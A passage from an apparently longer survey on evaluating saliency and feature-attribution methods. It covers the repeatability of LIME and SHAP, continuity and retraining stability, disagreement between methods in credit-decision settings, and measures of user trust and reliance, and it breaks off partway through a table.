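Conversely, a method can vary a lot and have no bias. The two maps from single masks, (−0.1, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.4), are both badly wrong, but their average, (0.35, 0.05), is exactly right. This matters to a developer who wants the average influence of a word over 100,000 reviews that contain it. If each score has a random error of 0.1, independent between reviews, the average has an error of about 0.0003. A method that is always too high by 0.05 would be more accurate on a single review, but its average would still be too high by 0.05.

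Covert and Lee measured the bias and variance of KernelSHAP by explaining one prediction from census income data 250 times and comparing the results with the true Shapley values. Nearly all of the error was variance. They also tested their own variant of KernelSHAP, which is provably unbiased, and found that it varied significantly more. They recommend the ordinary version because it had virtually no bias. When bias is this small, a more repeatable explanation is also a more accurate estimate of the Shapley values.

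Repeatability and faithfulness can conflict in the choice of LIME's kernel width. A wider kernel gives weight to more samples, so the scores vary less between runs, but they also move further from the effects of erasing single words. A narrow kernel is better for a user who wants to know those effects, even though its scores are less stable. A stronger penalty on large coefficients also tends to make the scores more stable but less faithful, and an extreme penalty makes every score zero on every run. To manage this conflict, *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting at which the linear model still fits the original model well near the input.

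Visani and colleagues show how much these settings matter. They used LIME to explain a credit model trained on data from Italian lenders, running it ten times on a customer the model correctly classed as a good payer. With one choice of kernel width and penalty, the runs agreed, and the main reasons were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments in the past year. With another choice, every run gave a different explanation. The stable reasons also make financial sense, but this shows only that they are plausible.

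Rankings can also vary because the model relies almost equally on several features. Conti and colleagues note that even a faithful method gets a low stability score in this case. An accurate explanation would report a tie or an unordered group of features. In the churn table, LIME's top four features were clearly separated from the rest for only about 30% of inputs, while its top six were clearly separated for about 60%. A developer could therefore make the explanation more reliable by naming six features instead of four, without drawing more samples.

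### A radiologist and a developer disagree

A radiologist and a developer interviewed by Boggust and colleagues disagreed about whether saliency methods should be deterministic. The radiologist worried that a non-deterministic method would highlight slightly different parts of an X-ray on each run, when a small area can decide the diagnosis. Relying on one map could skew the radiologist's judgement, and studying several would take too long. The developer, who uses saliency methods to find spurious correlations, welcomed the variation. Several sets of features may each be enough for a model's prediction, and the developer hoped that repeated runs would reveal all of them.

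The radiologist's objection is valid for any method that uses random sampling. If the highlighted area moves because the program drew different masks, the movement contains no information about the patient. A radiologist who needs a single map should get one made with enough samples to make the movement negligible, or at least a warning about which areas are uncertain. Fixing the random seed would produce the same map each time, but that map would still depend on which masks the program happened to draw.

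The developer is right that models can have several sufficient reasons, but random variation doesn't always reveal them. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each word, and extra runs of KernelSHAP would only scatter around these numbers. Erasing one word at a time gives both a score of zero, because the other word still triggers the prediction. But a method that searches for a smallest sufficient set of words from a random starting point would return "awful" on some runs and "dreadful" on others. Both answers are correct, so this variance is not error. The earlier argument that widely differing runs must be inaccurate depends on there being a single correct map.

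The developer therefore needs a method that returns several reasons, and it doesn't have to be random. A program could list every minimal sufficient set in a fixed order and give the same list each time. For a long text, that could mean checking an enormous number of subsets, so random search may be the only practical way to find some of the minimal sufficient sets. The developer can then run the model on the words in each set alone and keep only the sets that reproduce the prediction.

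## Consistency across similar inputs, retrained models and different methods

Repeatability compares runs that differ only in their random seed. A saliency map can also change because the input is slightly different, a developer has retrained the model, or another method has computed the scores. Papers use "consistency" or "stability" for agreement between maps in all three cases, but in each there may be a good reason for the map to change. For example, the reason given for refusing a loan might differ between applicants with almost the same finances, change after the lender retrains its model, or depend on which program generates it.

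### Similar inputs

Continuity requires similar maps for nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of it in 2018, the local Lipschitz estimate. With $\phi(x)$ for the map of input $x$, it is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

where $N_\epsilon(x)$ contains the other inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input, so a low value means high continuity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP did worse on such tests than gradient methods. Random sampling could account for part of that gap. If two runs on the same input already differ by 0.1, a comparison with a neighbour at distance 0.001 gives a ratio of about 100, even if the model treats both inputs alike.

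A saliency map can be correct even when the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input is high. Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant's debts and missed payments from 0 to 1 and takes the larger rating as the risk. One applicant has ratings of 0.50 for debts and 0.49 for missed payments, and another has 0.49 and 0.50, so the risk is 0.50 for both. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second. The maps are therefore 1.41 apart while the inputs are only 0.014 apart, which gives a ratio of 100. If each applicant's two ratings differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 1,000. Both maps are still correct, because a slightly lower debt rating would reduce the first applicant's risk but not the second's.

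Measured against an applicant with ratings of zero, the Shapley values are 0.255 and 0.245 for the first applicant and 0.245 and 0.255 for the second, and the ratio is 1. They measure how much each rating adds to the risk of someone with no warning signs, which hardly differs between the two applicants. So whether a faithful map must change sharply between similar inputs depends partly on what its scores mean.

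If the model's output itself jumps, Shapley values must jump too. They sum to the difference between the model's output and a fixed reference output, so for two inputs with the same reference

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) - \sum_i \phi_i(x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

With $p$ features, the two maps are therefore at least $|f(x) - f(x')|/\sqrt{p}$ apart. Suppose a decision tree with two features raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5 when debt payments reach 40% of income. Applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% then get maps at least 0.21 apart, and the ratio is at least 106. Models built from decision trees have many such steps, so an accurate description of them will often score badly on the Lipschitz estimate.

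In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues proposed measures that take the model's own change into account. All of them have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max(\Delta,\, \delta)}$$

where the division in the numerator is feature by feature and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $\Delta$ is the relative change in the input, the relative change in the model's internal representation, or the change in its output, depending on the measure. The neighbours $x'$ must belong to the same predicted class as $x$.

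Dividing by the change in output solves the problem with the decision tree, because the large change in the map is divided by a large change in the output. The problem with the two ratings remains, because both applicants have a risk of 0.50, so $\Delta$ is zero and the gradient gets about the worst score that $\delta$ allows. Dividing by the change in the internal representation instead may help, since a network that computes the larger of two numbers can have a unit that switches off when their order changes. Relative changes also give a lot of weight to tiny scores. A feature that moves from 0.001 to 0.003 counts for twenty times as much as one that moves from 0.50 to 0.55.

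Atanasova and colleagues use internal representations in a similar way for text. To measure "dataset consistency", they correlate the difference in the model's activations (the values its neurons compute) between two texts with the difference in the saliency scores. From each dataset, they used 2,000 pairs of texts with many words in common and 2,000 other pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.43 over all models and datasets. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, LIME was the only method that beat randomly assigned scores (0.24 against 0.13). One reason for these weak results may be that word positions in two texts don't correspond, which makes it hard to measure how much their saliency maps differ.

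### Smoothing a map

Developers can make maps more continuous by averaging them over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the first applicant scores of about 0.53 for debts and 0.47 for missed payments, and the second applicant the reverse. The Lipschitz ratio falls from 100 to about 6. But missed payments now make up almost half of the first applicant's total score, although a slightly better payment record would not have reduced that person's risk.

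SmoothGrad's map is the exact gradient of another model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the input. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023), Tan and Tian proved that combining a model with a smoothing function makes its explanations more robust, and that SmoothGrad can become less faithful to the original model as it becomes more robust. Their experiments with six explanation methods supported the theory. They also proved that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a model that is already smooth gets robust explanations without losing faithfulness.

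How much faithfulness smoothing loses depends on the size of the changes that the user cares about. If the first applicant's debt rating falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the risk falls by only 0.01, because missed payments then determine the risk. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.10 and the smoothed one a fall of 0.05. Both overestimate the fall, but the smoothed gradient is closer. For a tiny change in the debt rating, the plain gradient is exactly right, while the smoothed one predicts about half the actual change in risk.

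A faithful method should therefore be expected to give similar inputs similar maps only when the model behaviour that its scores describe is also similar. If the maps change sharply and that behaviour does not, the method is at fault, but finding such a fault requires examining the model as well as the maps.

### Retrained models

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and a model trained again on the same data with another random seed may also work differently. If it does, a faithful method should give a different map. Atanasova and colleagues built this into a test they call "rationale consistency", which they compute as follows:

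1. They train five models of the same architecture from different seeds, and create five more with random weights and no training.
2. For a pair of models and one text, they measure how far apart the activations are.
3. They measure how far apart the two saliency maps are, by subtracting one set of scores from the other and ignoring the signs.
4. They compute the Spearman correlation between the two distances.

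A high correlation means that the maps differ most where the models differ most. A method that returned the same map for every model would fail, no matter how stable it was. The table shows some of the correlations for three datasets: pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other, film reviews, and tweets.

| Model and dataset | Random scores | LIME | Sampled Shapley values | Erasure | Length of the gradient |
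|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, film reviews | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Transformer, tweets | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| CNN, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| CNN, film reviews | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, sentence pairs | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
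| LSTM, film reviews | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The CNN, a convolutional network, has a simpler architecture than the other two models. No method did best in every case. Atanasova and colleagues write that erasure was best for the LSTM on all three datasets, but their figures show this only for film reviews.

The random scores have a correlation of 0.43 for the CNN on film reviews, although they contain no information about any model. Something other than the models' reasoning, perhaps text length, must produce this correlation, which makes LIME's 0.58 in the same row much less impressive. Including untrained models may also make the test too easy, because a method could get a good correlation just by giving trained and untrained models different maps, without detecting the subtler differences between two trained models.

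Activations are also an imperfect guide to how a model reasons, so the idea behind rationale consistency is sounder than this way of measuring it. Two networks can compute exactly the same outputs with their neurons in a different order. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would find a large difference between them, but a faithful saliency method should give both the same saliency scores.

### One ranking for many models

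Some researchers want explanations to survive retraining unchanged. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this is impossible when features are correlated. The work is a preprint by three independent researchers, and the central proof takes four lines. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value across many inputs. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. A ranking is

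- *faithful* to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$;
- *stable* if it is the same for every model;
- *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

"Complete" here does not refer to scores that sum to a total. The proof also requires what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.

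Suppose a lender's model A computes an applicant's risk as 0.3 for low income plus 0.1 for high debts. After retraining, model B computes it as 0.1 for low income plus 0.3 for high debts. Most applicants who have one problem also have the other, so the two models give nearly everyone the same risk. Income is more important in A and debt is more important in B. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Assume that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
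2. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say income.
3. Because it is stable, it also puts income first for model B.
4. Because it is faithful, it must put debt first for model B, which is a contradiction. Putting debt first in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with model A.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. "Stable" means that the same ranking must be used for every model, and the Rashomon property means that the models need different rankings. The argument doesn't use correlation. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer, along with 304 other theorems and lemmas. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but it can't show that this kind of stability is desirable.

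It is more informative to measure how often retraining reverses a ranking. Correlation between features matters here because of how many models for tables learn. XGBoost, a popular program, trains decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If income and debt carry nearly the same information, the feature used by the first trees gets most of the importance, because the other has little left to add. Which feature comes first can depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues derive that, at a correlation of $\rho$, the leading feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. For $\rho = 0.9$ this is 5.3, but in their experiments with simulated data the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

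Their experiments give strong evidence that reversals happen. In 50 XGBoost models trained to classify breast tumours, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks 48% of the time, where 50% is the maximum. Some of the instability came from using different test patients for each model. When the training and test patients stayed the same, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. Neural networks had 380 unstable pairs, and sampling noise explains little of that, since repeated KernelSHAP runs on one fixed network produced only 47.

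### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the less common order. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

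The survey doesn't support Caraker and colleagues' introductory claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets. A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has just one unstable pair of features, even if both rank near the bottom. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could cross the threshold by chance. A pair that flips in only 5% of models in the long run has an 8% chance of crossing it, by flipping in three or more out of 20. With twenty such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one would cross is 79%. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because unstable pairs can go undetected with only 20 models, but these chance crossings could also make it too high.

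For credit, the evidence is more mixed than their introduction suggests. There they write that SHAP can name income as the top driver in about half of the retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half, at correlations of 0.7 to 0.85. In their own case studies, even much higher correlations often left the order intact:

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order flips |
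|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
| Simulated | Credit score and years in employment | 0.92 | 12% |
| Lending Club, 32,581 real loans | Age and length of credit history | 0.86 | Not unstable |
| German Credit, 1,000 real applicants | Type of job and having a telephone | Above 0.3 | 40% |

Caraker and colleagues explain that retraining can reverse the ranking of two correlated features only if they are also similar in importance. In the Lending Club data, age contributes about three times as much as credit history, so retraining doesn't reverse them.

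The reasons given for individual refusals can be less stable. Another simulation used 25 models and 10,000 loan applications, with five kinds of income correlated at 0.7 and three unrelated features. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% got a different top reason depending on the model, most often salary instead of bonus or the reverse. The five kinds of income were built to resemble one another, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often real lenders' reasons would change. The simulation shows that reasons can change for many people when a lender's data contain several near-duplicate features.

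### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training $M$ models and averaging the importance of each feature:

$$\bar{\varphi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \varphi_j(f_i)$$

Diversified Aggregation of SHAP (DASH) averages feature importance across models, with a recommended minimum of 25. Two features that are equally important on average should be tied, which makes the ranking stable but no longer complete. Training 25 models for every explanation would be wasteful, so the suggested procedure starts with five and adds more only for pairs of features whose order remains uncertain. This would take an estimated 12 models on average.

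Averages of a finite number of models will rarely tie exactly, so somebody has to decide when a difference is too small to count. Caraker and colleagues take the average difference in importance between the two features, $\bar{d}$, and divide its size by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{M}\,|\bar{d}|}{s}$$

$s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. They report a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96. If it is higher, they conclude that at most about 2.5% of single models reverse the order. This doesn't follow from their formula for that share, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $M = 25$ models and $Z = 1.96$, the formula gives 35%. A high $Z$ shows that the average difference is probably real, but the two features may well be in the opposite order in the single model a lender uses.

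The evidence that averaging stabilises a ranking also needs a closer look. For the two tumour measurements, Caraker and colleagues report that the order flipped 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages of 25 models and never with averages of 50. But they had only 50 models, so there was just one average of 50 and nothing to compare it with. Their formula for the number of models needed is

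$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap in importance and $\sigma$ the noise. It aims for an error rate of 5% and gives about 120 models for this pair. With 50, about 14% of averages should still be in the wrong order. Simulated data give better support for a partial improvement: averages of 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%.

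### What an averaged explanation explains

A lender normally uses one model to make its decisions, and Caraker and colleagues state that DASH leaves this model unchanged. The average therefore describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and the model in use may be quite different.

Suppose the lender uses model A and refuses anyone with a risk of 0.25 or more. An applicant with a low income and high debts has a risk of 0.4. A higher income would reduce it to 0.1 and secure the loan, but paying off the debts would only reduce it to 0.3. Averaging the scores from models A and B gives 0.2 for both problems, so fixing either appears to be enough. An applicant who then paid off only the debts would be refused again.

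American law suggests that the explanation should describe the model that made the decision. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which obliges lenders to explain refusals, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. A factor that mattered only in 24 models the lender never used doesn't clearly qualify. Caraker and colleagues suggest a notice stating that income and the debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". For an applicant refused using model A, this would overstate the role of debt.

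The law also makes some of the instability less serious. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but not to rank them, and under the official interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If income and debt are both listed, their order doesn't matter for the notice, but a change that removes a reason from the list matters more.

The same problem arises in discrimination audits, where an auditor may want to know whether a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Caraker and colleagues point out that postcode might be the third most important feature in one model and the eighth after retraining, and conclude that the audit depends on the seed and "not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute". But the two models may rely on postcodes to different degrees, and Caraker and colleagues accept elsewhere that SHAP computes each model's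 Shapley values correctly. If postcode had an importance of 0.30 in the model in use and 0.02 in 24 others, the average would be about 0.03, and the averaged ranking would hide the reliance on postcodes that the auditor was looking for.

Caraker and colleagues concede part of this. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average. A lender could do the same internally, using the deployed model's values for the notice and the average to check how much the reasons depend on chance in training.

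The lender could also deploy a combined model that averages the outputs of models A and B. The risk would then be 0.2 for low income plus 0.2 for high debts, and fixing either problem would actually secure the loan. The explanation would be faithful to the model in use and less dependent on any one seed. The combined model's signed Shapley values are the averages of the individual models' values, provided that all the models treat missing features in the same way. DASH, however, averages absolute values. A feature that scores +0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another has an average importance of 0.2 in DASH but no influence on the combined output. A combined model also has the drawback that every decision requires running all of its members.

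Averages are more useful to someone who isn't asking about a particular model. A medical researcher who wants to know which tumour measurements carry information about cancer should not draw conclusions from a ranking that retraining with another seed would reverse. If two measurements are nearly interchangeable, a tie is a better answer for the researcher than either ranking.

There is also a way to express uncertainty about correlated features without retraining. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, give each feature a range of shares in the variance of one model's predictions. They call a division of credit stable if no group of features receives less than the variance it produces when only that group varies. For a linear model with two features, weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and a positive joint term, the share of the first feature can lie anywhere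 in

$$\left[\frac{\beta_1^2\sigma_1^2}{V},\;\; \frac{\beta_1^2\sigma_1^2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2\sigma_{12}}{V}\right]$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance of the two features and $V$ the total variance of the predictions. If low income and high debts have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, income's share in model A is between 58% and 94% and debt's is between 6% and 42%. The ranges don't overlap, so model A relies more on income however one divides the shared part, even though retraining could reverse the order. These shares describe a whole population of applicants, however, and can't replace the reasons for one refusal.

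If a saliency map is used to support a claim about the data or the training procedure, it is reasonable to require that the map stay similar when the model is retrained. If the claim is about only one model, the map may change with retraining even when the method is faithful, because the retrained models may work differently.

### Different methods

Two saliency methods can give different reasons for the same model's prediction about the same applicant. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and found that the explanations often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they asked dealt with this by using ad hoc rules of thumb.

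Krishna and colleagues measure agreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two maps have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. If one method lists income, debt and age and another lists debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that push the output in the same direction in both maps.

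Any such figure needs a comparison with chance. Two random rankings of $p$ features share, on average, a fraction $k/p$ of their top $k$. This is 0.5 for the top five of ten columns and 0.025 for the top five words of a 200-word review. Even a high figure can mislead, as in the tumour experiment by Caraker and colleagues. They compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model becomes. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 (97%) were also unstable under permutation importance. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so about 164 of the 180 would be expected by chance.

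Agreement would be good evidence of faithfulness if methods made independent mistakes. Suppose there are ten features, and each of two methods finds the most important one 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Both are right 49% of the time and both make the same mistake 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If both methods always made the same mistakes, they would always agree but be right only 70% of the time, the same as either method alone.

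Many saliency methods make the same mistakes. For a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad agree almost perfectly, but in the flat region they all miss the input's influence on the output. Agreement is more convincing when the methods work differently, as relevance propagation and erasure do, though even these can use the same baseline.

When methods disagree, one of them can still be right. In one of the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, the length of BERT's gradient identified nearly every planted token, while integrated gradients identified fewer than half, so the two methods shared only about half of their top two tokens. A developer who distrusted both because they disagreed would have rejected an almost perfect result.

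Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as erasure, LIME and Shapley values do when they score "dull" in "Never dull". Developers can therefore check for errors by comparing methods that are supposed to estimate the same quantity. If KernelSHAP and an exact calculation treat missing features in the same way and still disagree after many samples, one of the programs has an error. If the methods measure different quantities, the developer has to decide which quantity the user needs, and can't do so by choosing the result that most methods agree on.

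Lenders face this choice in practice. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested several companies' explanation tools on credit models. They treated agreement between tools separately from how well each tool describes a model, and found no tool that was best for every purpose.

For scoring systems that award points for each factor, the official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable methods that can give different reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for debt. People who only just passed average 25 and 40, so the larger gap is in debt. All applicants average 35 and 42, so the larger gap is in income.

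Both reasons are accurate, but they answer different questions because they use different baselines. The comparison with people who only just passed is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have been enough for a loan. A lender could compute both and send whichever reason it preferred, much as it could try several random seeds and choose among the results, except that here each answer could be fully repeatable. An auditor can detect this more easily if the lender has to choose its method and baseline before seeing any applicant's reasons.

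## What trust means and why it is a disputed criterion

An applicant or loan officer may believe an inaccurate reason for a loan refusal or disbelieve an accurate one. Developers have to study people to measure trust, but they can measure computational cost and consistency without doing so.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the user's behavior, such as accepting the system's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. An employee may also distrust a system but rely on it because the job requires it.

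Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that trust requires risk. A loan officer trusts a credit score only if they know it could be wrong and would mind if the applicant defaulted. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. The officer may trust the model to predict defaults but not to treat men and women alike, so "Do you trust this system?" has no single answer.

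People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's capability "calibration". Trust that matches capability only on average can still lead to worse decisions than accepting every answer. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user accepts 80 of its answers, chosen at random. The user will typically accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, making the correct decision in 68 cases. Accepting every answer would have given 80. Trust also has to vary with the system's capability, which Lee and See call "resolution", and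 follow changes in it from one moment to the next, which they call "temporal specificity". Calibrated trust here covers all three, meaning trust that is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

Another concept is satisfaction, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define in *Metrics for Explainable AI* as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To test actual rather than perceived understanding, they suggest asking users to predict what the system will do. Better understanding can lower trust. For example, a user who learns that a classifier recognises ships by the water around them has good reason to doubt its answer for a ship in dry dock.

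### Trust in the model and trust in the explanation

A person can trust an explanation without trusting the model, or trust the model without trusting the explanation. A loan applicant may believe that a lender's letter reports the model's reasons accurately but think those reasons are bad. A doctor may rely on a diagnostic model with a long record of correct answers while ignoring its heatmaps.

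Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call the doctor's trust extrinsic, because it comes from the model's observed behaviour. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reached its answer and to find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. Someone who doesn't know how experts read breast scans can't gain intrinsic trust from a heatmap, however clear.

How much a user trusts a saliency map should determine how much the map affects their trust in the model. A user who thinks heatmaps are arbitrary has no reason to worry about an odd one. Liao and colleagues suggest that people's trust in an explanation could depend on whether it makes its limits clear.

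A questionnaire can easily mix up trust in the explanation with trust in the model. *Trust in automation* scales are meant to measure trust in systems, but *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) includes the item "The explanation provides security" in its scale. A user could agree with that statement and still consider the model unreliable.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

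The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a minimal questionnaire asks users whether they trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. They recommend repeating the questions during the task, because trust changes. A single mistake that no human would make can leave a user sceptical of everything the system does, including what it does well.

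Longer questionnaires sometimes score trust and distrust separately. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, the two scores had a correlation of −0.6, which might suggest that distrust is more than a lack of trust. But the scores were also noisy. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items, was 0.729 for trust and 0.684 for distrust. The standard correction for this noise gives

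$$\frac{-0.6}{\sqrt{0.729 \times 0.684}} \approx -0.85$$

so the two attitudes may be close to opposites after all.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested a satisfaction questionnaire by having eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The test suggests that people notice a visibly poor explanation, but a misleading heatmap can look as polished as a faithful one.

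How much people say they rely on a system only roughly predicts how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

Researchers can measure behaviour directly by counting how often a user's final decision agrees with the system's advice. But the user might have reached the same answer alone. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask users for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they switch to it. This measures the advice's influence, though users may sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

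Two measures separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the user starts out wrong and the system is right. Relative self-reliance covers those in which the user starts out right and the system is wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the system's right answer}}{\text{cases with the user wrong and the system right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{own right answers that the user keeps}}{\text{cases with the user right and the system wrong}}$$

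A user who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switches has the reverse. An explanation can raise one score while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to higher RAIR than feature-based ones but lower RSR than no explanation.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may change how they use it, since they have already committed to an answer. Researchers can instead show the advice from the start and report how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance).

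In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, because none of these shows whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to radiologists or loan officers.

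Experiments also tend to lack the risk that trust requires. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues examined seven text datasets commonly used to study explanations. They judged that only two or three involved tasks that take enough effort for people to depend on the system, and mistakes harmful enough to create a risk. If a participant already knows the answer, or loses nothing by getting it wrong, the experiment doesn't measure trust as they define it.

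### The argument for trust and its repair

Papers on explainable AI often give greater trust as a main aim. In medicine, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, describe the hope that explanations will increase clinicians' appropriate trust and so lead to wider adoption. Without the word "appropriate", the argument for trust as a criterion runs as follows:

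1. Explanations exist to help people decide whether to rely on a system.
2. People do not use what they do not trust.
3. An explanation that raises trust therefore serves its purpose.

There is some historical support for the second step. Hoffman and colleagues recall that doctors were unwilling to accept early expert systems' diagnoses on faith, so developers built the first systems that gave explanations. Lee and See also conclude that people tend to reject automation they don't trust. The step is broadly right, though there are exceptions, such as employees who have to use a system whether or not they trust it.

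The conclusion is plausible when users distrust a system that is usually right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this will reduce under-reliance more than it increases over-reliance.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. The second premise is a reason to want people to trust a good system, but not to want them to trust its mistakes. People deciding whether to rely on a system must also be able to decide against it, and when the system is wrong, an explanation that raises trust makes them less likely to do so.

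One can repair the argument by concluding instead that an explanation serves its purpose if it raises trust where the system is right and lowers it where the system is wrong. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues similarly expand the usual aim of building trust to include distrust of systems that don't deserve trust.

Under this version, an explanation can also make a poor model useful. Suppose a credit model is right about half of all applicants, which is no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model is always right about employees and always wrong about the self-employed, a loan officer can get the right answer for every applicant by reversing the model's answers for the self-employed. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer now knows when to trust it.

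### A hundred cases

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One group of users sees no saliency maps, another sees persuasive maps that make every answer look well founded, and a third sees informative maps that look worse when the answer is wrong. A reliance decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct reliance decisions |
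|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive map | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
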